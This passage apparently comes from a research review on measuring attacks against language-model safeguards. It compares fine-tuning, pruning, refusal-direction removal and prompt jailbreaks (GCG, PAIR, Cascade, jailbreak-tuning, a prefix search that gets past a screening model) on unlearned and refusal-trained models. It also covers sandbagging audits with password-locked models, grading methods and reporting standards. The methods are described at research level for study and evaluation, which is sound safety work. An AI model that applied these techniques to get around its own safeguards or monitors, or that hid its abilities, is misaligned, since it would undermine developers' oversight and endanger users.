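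The two attacks also differed in their effects on the later stages. Training on harmful answers lowered the model's scores for refusal words such as "Sorry" at the start of a reply about twice as much as the identity attack did. The identity attack did more damage to the model's ability to complete a refusal. When the experimenters wrote the opening of a refusal into the reply, the model with the new identity was more likely than the model trained on harmful answers to continue with harmful content.

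So two attacks of the same kind did almost equal harm in different ways. Leong and colleagues studied only one model and did not compare fine-tuning attacks with prompt attacks, so those two may still share mechanisms. But their result makes similar success rates weak evidence of a similar cause, and Che and colleagues cite it as a possible limitation of their own argument.

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, used commercial services to fine-tune models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They added the same jailbreak prompts to the harmful training examples and the later test requests. In most tests, only 2% of the training examples were harmful. Prompts that worked better on the original models also tended to make stronger fine-tuning attacks. An attacker could therefore search for good prompts cheaply and keep the best for fine-tuning, which cost about $50 per run.

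Murphy and colleagues caution that they had few data points, especially for prompts that worked well without fine-tuning. A prompt's strength on its own also can't be all that matters. Harmless instructions about the style of the answer don't jailbreak a model by themselves, but adding them to the training examples raised GPT-4o's harmfulness score from about 0.35 to 0.7 or more. The correlation shows which prompts make the strongest attacks, not which models are weakest, so it gives little support to the idea that manipulating a model predicts its resistance to prompts.

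### Predicting prompt attacks from manipulations

The table compares manipulations with prompt attacks in four tests from the 2025 study. The last column gives the number of models on which the better of LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning did at least as well as the prompt attack.

| Prompt attack | Models | Correlation with manipulations | Fine-tuning at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five standard attacks | 65 unlearned | Positive for embedding and latent perturbation, pruning and harmless fine-tuning | 64 |
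| UK AI Security Institute's secret attack | 65 unlearned | Weaker, and clearest for pruning and harmless fine-tuning | 60 |
| Best of five standard attacks | 9 from the refusal experiment | No clear correlation | 8 |
| Cascade | 9 from the refusal experiment | Positive | No general advantage |

Che and colleagues report p-values near zero for the standard attacks on unlearned models, but warn against treating them as formal tests because the models are not independent. With 65 independent models, a correlation above about 0.24 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. If snapshots from the same training run were so alike that the 65 models amounted to only eight independent ones, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.71.

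The UK institute's attack is a better test because only the team members affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning still tended to succeed on the models that this attack broke, although the correlations were weaker than for the standard attacks. Casper suggests that evaluators could use pruning as a proxy for prompt attacks they don't yet know about.

Manipulation results were less informative about a different set of questions. Models' scores on the institute's own test of dual-use biology correlated with their WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64, which accounts for about 41% of the variation. Che and colleagues used a linear regression to predict the institute's scores from WMDP-Bio, then checked whether success in manipulating the models explained the remaining errors. Success correlated only weakly with those errors for every manipulation except pruning and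 harmless fine-tuning. A tester may therefore learn something about new attacks on the same test without learning much about what the model would reveal on another.

Even a real correlation would be of little use if testers could learn just as much by running more prompts. To check this, Che and colleagues used the results of a few attacks to predict the worst result from six other prompt attacks, including the institute's. They left out all the models from one unlearning method at a time, so the regression was always tested on a method it had not been fitted to. With four attacks as inputs, the predictions correlated with the true worst cases at 0.77 when all four were prompts and at 0.83 when the set could include manipulations. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained, about 59% and 69%.

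That comparison favours manipulations, because each figure is for the best set of inputs. The researchers left out one prompt attack at a time, and the remaining five form only five sets of four. Adding six manipulations raises the number of sets to 330, and the best of 330 will tend to look better than the best of five, even if manipulations provide no special information. Che and colleagues also point out that the five best sets of three attacks each contained at least one manipulation, but about 91% of all possible sets of three do, so five sets chosen at random would all contain one about 60% of the time.

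They argue that the experiment is more likely to understate the value of manipulations than to overstate it. GCG and AutoPrompt were the most effective prompt attacks, and their results correlated at 0.88, so a tester who had run one could predict the other fairly well. A truly new attack might not resemble any earlier prompt, so manipulations could add more to the prediction. This argument is reasonable, but the study had only one secret attack to test it on, and manipulations correlated less well with that attack.

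Manipulating the model did not consistently improve predictions of the average, rather than worst-case, success of prompt attacks. Other prompt attacks predicted it best.

### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

For an unlearned model *m*, let *F*(*m*) be the larger of the gains from LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning, and let *P*(*m*) be the largest gain from a prompt. Fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate if

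*F*(*m*) ≥ *P*(*m*).

This was true of 64 of the 65 models for the standard prompts and 60 for the institute's secret attack, so fine-tuning underestimated that attack on the other five. Che and colleagues found this pattern by experiment, and no theorem guarantees it. The models were all derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which makes 64 out of 65 weaker evidence than it would be if the models were unrelated. If all five exceptions for the institute's attack came from the same training run, the estimate would have failed on most of the snapshots from one unlearning method.

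The inequality is also easier to satisfy when testers search poorly for prompts, and the limits on the standard attacks probably made *P*(*m*) too low. Fine-tuning scored as little as 1.4 points higher than the GCG prefix that Łucki and colleagues adapted to unlearning.

A cautious estimate may also be too high to be useful. Manipulation restored 40 points to the best model made by representation rerouting and 31 to the best one made by RMU, which suggests that the rerouted model is weaker. But the best prompts restored 2 points to the rerouted model and 8 to the RMU model, which suggests the opposite. A tester has some reason to expect that a model that withstands fine-tuning will also withstand prompts, but when a model doesn't withstand fine-tuning, the size of the gain can't show how weak it is to prompts or whether another model would be safer.

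### Refusal-trained models and conversations

The experiment on refusal was too small to test for correlations. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship with the standard prompts. The positive correlation with Cascade comes from the same nine models, so it is also uncertain. Three components explained 96% of the variation here, but this is less surprising than it would be for 65 models, because nine models can differ from their average in only eight independent ways.

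Fine-tuning failed to outdo the standard prompts only on Lexi-Uncensored, which matters little. Its failure to outdo Cascade, an attack from the company Haize Labs, is more serious because it means fine-tuning did not give a cautious estimate of how well the strongest prompt attack in the refusal experiment would work. Cascade holds a conversation with its target, while all the other attacks in the study used a single message, including those on fine-tuned models. A tester might do better by fine-tuning a model and then attacking it through conversation, but the study did not try this.

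Closed models do face attacks of this kind. Cisco, which sells security products, found in *Proprietary Problems* (2026) that multi-turn attacks sometimes succeeded against every leading model it tested, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The lowest success rate was 7.89%, for Nova 2 Lite.

### Models trained to resist fine-tuning

A developer could make fine-tuning a misleading guide to a model's weakness to prompts by training the model to resist fine-tuning attacks. If that training blocked a tester's fine-tuning attack but left prompts effective, *F*(*m*) could fall below *P*(*m*) without the model becoming any safer for its users.

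In the 2025 study, this did not happen to the best version of TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning. Manipulation raised its biology score by 8 points, while the best prompt raised it by 1. Hossain and colleagues also found that the official TAR model only partly resisted manipulation. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 below the undefended model's. They ran no prompt attacks, so their results can't show whether prompts would have worked better.

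Kuo and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction beat fine-tuning on several models built to resist fine-tuning. On BeaverTails requests to Llama-3.1-8B, direction removal succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 83% against TAR, compared with 73% and 50% for fine-tuning. It also did better on the undefended model, succeeding 99% of the time compared with 77%. Direction removal isn't a prompt, so these results don't contradict the inequality, but a tester who used only fine-tuning would have underestimated how much harm the model could do.

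Prefilling, the closest thing to a prompt in their experiments, worked far less often against TAR than fine-tuning did. But they used the same generic opening for every request, and an attacker could tailor the opening to each one.

PATCHER, the defence that trains against longer simulated attacks, comes closer to a counterexample. Its developers reported that PAIR succeeded against the defended model 53.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on harmful examples from BeaverTails, the model gave harmful answers to only 18.2% of AdvBench requests, so a tester who relied on that attack would have badly underestimated the model's weakness to prompts. Fine-tuning on examples from Toxic-DPO instead produced harmful answers to 71.4% of requests, so a tester who also tried that attack would have avoided the mistake.

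With ordinary safety training instead of PATCHER, PAIR succeeded 95.5% of the time, more often than any of the three fine-tuning attacks on AdvBench. The comparison is rough, because PAIR normally tailors its prompts to each request and only a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful. But it suggests that the cautious estimate depends on a thorough search for the best fine-tuning attack, including attacks that use data the developer did not use to train the defence.

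### Hidden abilities and safety cases

Nobody knows how much knowledge is left in an unlearned model, so a tester can't be sure that fine-tuning has recovered all of it. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a password-locked model, which does badly at a task unless the prompt contains a particular password. They then know both what the model can do and which prompt brings the ability out. The password corresponds to the rare, untried prompt that worries Casper, and researchers can test whether someone who doesn't know it can recover the ability by fine-tuning.

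Often the answer is yes. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to bring out a model's hidden abilities, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow subject. Reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to judge the model's answers, also often worked but was somewhat less reliable. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, evaluates methods for bringing out hidden abilities in password-locked models.

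The choice of training examples still matters. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training on one correct demonstration of the tested task recovered hidden abilities where prompting was unreliable, but training on other tasks did not. A tester who fine-tunes on the wrong tasks could therefore get a low estimate of a model's abilities and mistake it for a cautious one. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

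Casper proposes using the inequality in safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He observes that, in experiments so far, fine-tuning has been at least as good as any other method at bringing out a harmful ability, even one hidden behind an unknown trigger. If this holds generally, a closed model that stays harmless after fine-tuning on a few examples should also stay harmless whatever its users type. For open-weight models, he claims only that such resistance could support an argument that a new model is probably no worse than the alternatives already available.

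Cascade and the five exceptions for the institute's attack give reason to doubt that fine-tuning is always at least as good as prompting. A developer could allow for them by using several kinds of fine-tuning, removing the refusal direction, and attacking the altered models through long conversations. It is harder to meet the other condition, that the model stays harmless. Casper estimated in 2025 that the best defences could withstand only dozens of fine-tuning examples, and the defences tested since then have mostly failed against stronger attacks. For now, the argument works best for a model that never had the dangerous ability. It can't yet support the release of a capable model whose safety depends on refusal or unlearning.

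## What a successful attack does and does not show

An attack that gets correct biology answers out of an unlearned model may have uncovered knowledge the model still had, or it may have supplied that knowledge itself. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, a June 2025 paper by Feng, Xu and colleagues, argues that testers often can't tell which. Even a model that still has the knowledge and complies with a request for it may give a useless answer. Success rates in different papers also may not measure the same thing.

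### Whether the attack supplied the answers

Feng and colleagues first tested fine-tuning on Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark of invented authors existed, so it couldn't have known anything about them. They produced 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of 200 authors, then fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Learning about one invented author shouldn't help a model answer questions about another, yet accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. The questions evidently share some pattern that helps a model choose, perhaps that the right answer tends to be the longest. A tester who saw such a rise after fine-tuning an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered knowledge. The experiment rules out learned facts as the cause only if no author had questions in both the training and test sets.

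The format of the training data mattered too. One of their models had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and another from full texts. They fine-tuned each on harmless questions and, separately, on harmless texts. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. An attack may therefore fail only because the tester guessed the wrong format, which would make the unlearning look more effective than it is.

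A prompt can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues had used an adapted GCG search to find a prefix of 100 tokens that brought an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio back to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compared the information the prefix could hold with the information needed for that many answers:

prefix: 100 × log<sub>2</sub> 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

answers: 1,300 × log<sub>2</sub> 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

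The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry 14.97 bits, and choosing one of four options takes 2 bits. By this count, the prefix can hold just enough bits to encode the answers.

The second figure is too high. A prefix that held the answers to only the first 520 questions would need 1,040 bits. Guessing on the other 780 would get about 195 right, for a total of 715 out of 1,300, or 55%. A code that spread its errors over all the questions could in theory reach the same score with about 380 bits, so the prefix had more than enough room.

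But a prefix with room to store answers does not necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues tuned their prefix on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The other answers were not used in the search, so it could not have copied them into the prefix. The search also compared the unlearned model's activations with the original model's, which is another way for information to enter the prefix, but it did so only on the text used for tuning.

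Judging attacks by capacity alone would also cast doubt on some that can hardly have taught a model anything. Łucki and colleagues raised the same model's score by deleting 0.9% of its seven billion weights. Specifying which weights to delete takes roughly 500 million bits, yet nobody would conclude that the deletions gave the model the answers.

To support their estimate, Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then tuned a prefix on this copy with seven questions. When they put the prefix before the test questions, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that optimising a prompt can inject knowledge.

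Another possible explanation is that the prefix helped the ordinary model, which had never unlearned anything, use what it already knew. The best prompt in the study by Che and colleagues similarly raised the original Llama model from 70% to 75%. Tuning a second prefix on the ordinary model would help to separate the two explanations. If it worked equally well, the copy's memorised answers would not be needed to explain the gain. Whatever the cause, if a prefix can add 14 points to a model with nothing to recover, a similar gain on an unlearned model is weak evidence that unlearning failed.

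### How far the replies answer the objection

Che and colleagues partly address this by tuning their universal attacks on questions that were not in the test. This rules out copied answers, but not a trick that works on multiple-choice questions in general, like whatever Phi-1.5 learned from the invented authors.

Recovery after training on unrelated text answers the objection better, since Wikipedia articles could hardly have taught the model either the facts or the tricks. However, the largest gains came from fine-tuning on biology papers, so this answer covers only part of what the attacks recovered. Zhang and colleagues' quantisation experiment is cleaner evidence, because rounding the model's weights uses no text.

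The third reply is that recovery was fast. For most of the unlearning methods, a single training step on 64 passages added more than 25 points, which is at least 318 correct answers. A model that guesses already gets about a quarter of the questions right, so it would have to learn about 424 answers to gain that many. That is nearly seven answers per passage, from passages chosen because they were not hazardous. The passages came from papers, not quizzes, so they are also unlikely to have taught the model how to pick an option. But they were about biology, so this is evidence of fast recovery only from related text.

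None of these replies includes the most direct control, which is to run the same attack on a model that never learned the material. The closest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose models were trained on data with certain biology texts filtered out and then resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning on those texts. A few steps of fine-tuning evidently don't teach this knowledge to a model that lacks it. The objection is therefore strong against long optimised prefixes and unbounded soft prompts, but it doesn't overturn the finding that unlearning mostly left the knowledge in place.

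Feng and colleagues suggest another check, the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a ten-token prompt produces a 50-token passage, the ratio is 5, and much of the passage probably came from the model. A low ratio proves little, since a model can learn a fact without memorising any particular wording.

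### Picking a letter and writing an answer

A multiple-choice score also depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. One way is to take whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability. Another is to ignore the letters and compare the probabilities of the answers' full texts. Long answers would lose automatically, because every extra token lowers the total probability, so the tester averages over the tokens:

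score(*a*) = (1/|*a*|) · log *p*(*a* | question),

where |*a*| is the number of tokens in answer *a*. The tester can also let the model write freely and check what it wrote.

The two scoring methods gave very different results for the adapted GCG prefix. Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% on WMDP-Bio when they compared letters, but 26.3% when they checked the model's written answers. The gap was similar after fine-tuning, which brought the letter scores back to about the original model's level but raised the text scores less, especially after unlearning by negative preference optimisation.

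An attack may restore a model's ability to recognise the right multiple-choice option without restoring its ability to state the answer. Recognition still shows that some knowledge is present, provided the attack hasn't taught the model to pick the right option without knowing the answer. But someone planning to misuse a model will rarely have four options to choose from. A fair comparison also needs the original model's score in each format, because writing an answer is harder than picking a letter even for a model that has unlearned nothing.

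The answer format can reverse the ranking of unlearning methods. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues searched for suffixes that would make Zephyr-7B and two unlearned versions of it answer correctly, and counted a success when the suffix was short enough. The unlearned models did slightly worse than the original when the right letter only had to score higher than the other three, and much worse when it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. When the models had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate on biology, but preference optimisation tended to raise it above the original's.

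### How StrongREJECT grades a reply

Attacks on refusal need a different measure, because a request for instructions has no answer key. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that most existing measures gave models credit for not refusing, even when their replies were unhelpful. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were generally uninformative or incoherent.

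StrongREJECT gives a language model the request and the reply and asks whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The grader rates the last two from 1 to 5, and the software rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Then

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, the average of its rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5. The grader must treat a reply with no specific help as a refusal and, when in doubt about a rating, choose the higher one.

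Souly and colleagues checked this against human ratings. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 replies from 17 jailbreak methods and four models, and the median rating served as the correct score. The table compares some of the graders on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each grader's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 agreed with the labellers' ranking.

| Grader | Average overestimate | Average size of error | Correlation with human ranking |
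|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o-mini | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT as a small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

The search for refusal phrases ranked the jailbreaks so poorly that the reverse order would have been more accurate. StrongREJECT's average error is small partly because many of the replies were harmless and easy to grade. On replies that people rated above zero, the GPT-4o-mini version had an average error of 0.196.

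The grader also can't test whether instructions would work. It rates how convincing they are, so a false answer can score highly. Scores from different graders agree only moderately, even on changes in a single model's behaviour. When Hossain and colleagues tampered with models, the correlations between the rise in StrongREJECT's score and the rises on three other safety tests ranged from 0.54 to 0.71.

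### What an attack costs the model in ability

An attack that removes a model's safeguards can also make the model less capable. In the most extreme case, Hossain and colleagues chose fine-tuning settings for harmfulness alone, and Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Most questions on that test have ten options, so the model lost more than four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. MMLU-Pro alone is an imperfect measure of ability, but it is a reasonable one here because large drops usually appeared on other tests too. When a model lost at least a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score, it also lost at least a tenth of its score on each of four other tests, of skills such as mathematics and programming, in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test.

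Prompts can have a similar effect without changing the weights. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, which would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary MMLU questions.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on questions with known answers. They used standing instructions or fine-tuning to make models refuse harmless biology or mathematics questions, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead had GPT-4o reword school mathematics problems to be about topics such as bombs, and Haiku refused 92.8% of them. To check that the rewording hadn't made the problems harder, they also reworded them to be about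 things like unicorns and kept only those the model could still solve.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (*U*<sub>base</sub> − *U*<sub>jail</sub>) / *U*<sub>base</sub>,

where *U*<sub>base</sub> is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse and *U*<sub>jail</sub> is the accuracy of the answers it gives under attack, leaving out refusals. A fall from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%.

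The tax varied widely between attacks that were similarly successful at overcoming refusal. Many-shot prompting reduced accuracy only a little, while PAIR and a related attack called TAP, which both rewrite the prompt, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Because the attacks with the lowest tax barely reduced accuracy, the refusal training itself can't have destroyed much ability. Fine-tuning also had a tax near zero, but Nikolić and colleagues trained the model on legitimate questions and answers, so the attack may have taught the model something as well as removing its refusals.

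PAIR did poorly here, although it was one of the two most effective jailbreaks in the tests by Souly and colleagues. Those tests asked for information that anyone with internet access could find within an hour, and a specific, plausible reply scored well. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a rewritten prompt may distract the model or blur a detail it needs. A jailbreak can therefore get a high StrongREJECT score and still greatly reduce the model's ability on harder tasks.

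A jailbroken model can keep most of its accuracy. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a May 2026 paper from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and tested them on five sets of biology and science questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with the maximum allowance for reasoning, lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the text with a cipher, which the stronger models were better at decoding. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches automatically for a prefix that gets past the separate model screening the conversation.

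The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to rewrite each request, caused the largest losses in the 2025 paper. In the 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues tested no attack of this kind. They also deliberately favored the attacker by trying ten ways of asking each question and keeping the best result, which is sensible for estimating danger because a real attacker would also try several.

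Jailbroken models still lost performance on difficult work. The average loss across models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science reasoning, and 12.0% on WMDP-Bio. In a preliminary test on an extended task, a subset of the jailbreaks lowered performance by 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. All the models were from one company and the questions were harmless, so the results may not carry over exactly. Still, the loss shrinks as models improve, and Zhu and colleagues advise against safety cases that rely on a jailbroken model being too confused to help.

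### Why success rates from different papers don't compare

Even a carefully measured success rate depends on the test as well as the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. They judged the replies by checking for refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives success rates for six of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

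| Attack | Refusal phrases (%) | Classifier (%) | Qwen3 judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

Translation was the best of all eight attacks by two measures and the worst by the third. In 31 of its 50 selected replies, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, and such a translation contains no refusal. PAIR beat GCG by two of the measures and lost to it by the other. Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate the Qwen3 judge against human judgments, and the same model helped write the persuasive prompts and guide PAIR, so its verdicts may be wrong.

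An attack's measured success rate depends as much on the number of attempts as on the judge. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. On Vicuna, repeated rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%, but rewriting was allowed up to 25 replies per request and DeepInception only one. When both were allowed up to five, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. This change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

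More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks would, over 50 independent attempts, wrongly count 39.5% of requests as broken. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 plain requests that it had refused every time in the main test, repeating each one 100 times. Every request succeeded at least once when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The Qwen3 judge counted 50% of the requests as successful, and one of the researchers, reading the replies informally, counted about 42%. So some of the apparent successes were false, but a single refusal was still poor evidence that the model would keep refusing.

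"One hundred attempts" is ambiguous. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) separates the number of random variants of a prompt, *N*, from the number of replies drawn for each variant, *M*. Suppose half of all variants never work and the other half work on 50% of tries. Four variants with one reply each succeed at least once 68% of the time, while one variant with four replies succeeds 47% of the time, although both use four attempts. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. The paper also disputes the common practice of extrapolating success with a fixed power law, because the exponent changed as *N* grew in tests on open models of up to nine billion weights. This analysis suits attacks that draw independent variants, such as random noise, but not GCG or PAIR, which learn from each attempt.

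The requests also differ between papers. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, and that other collections contain questions that are unanswerable or that GPT-4 readily answers. A set with many easy requests inflates every attack's score. Small sets also make scores less precise. At 90% confidence, the worst-case margin of error for an average score is about 12 percentage points with 50 requests, compared with 5 points for StrongREJECT's 313.

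Finally, attackers differ in their access to the model. If fine-tuning attacks succeed 90% of the time and prompt attacks 50% of the time, both rates may matter to the developer of an open-weight model, but customers of a closed chatbot can only use the prompt attacks.

### What a report of an attack should state

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another team would need to check a result. With the controls that unlearning tests require, a sound report would state:

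- what counts as a success, including any score threshold, and whether the percentage refers to replies or to requests with at least one successful reply;
- the exact model, its standing instructions and sampling settings, and what the attacker could see or change;
- which requests the testers used and how they chose them;
- how many prompt variants, replies and settings they tried, when they stopped, and how much computation went into gradients and helper models, preferably with success plotted against effort;
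- how often the unchanged request succeeds with the same number of replies;
- which judge scored the replies, whether it also guided the attack, and how often people agreed with it, including on replies picked out by a search;
- how well the attacked model does on tasks with known answers that are about as demanding as the feared misuse;
- for claims of recovered knowledge, what data shaped the attack, how much information it could have added (Feng and colleagues propose a fixed "injection budget"), what the same attack does to the original model and to one that never learned the material, and whether the knowledge appears in written answers as well as chosen letters;
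- how much the result varies when the whole attack runs again, with the best run as well as the average, because a real attacker can keep the best one.
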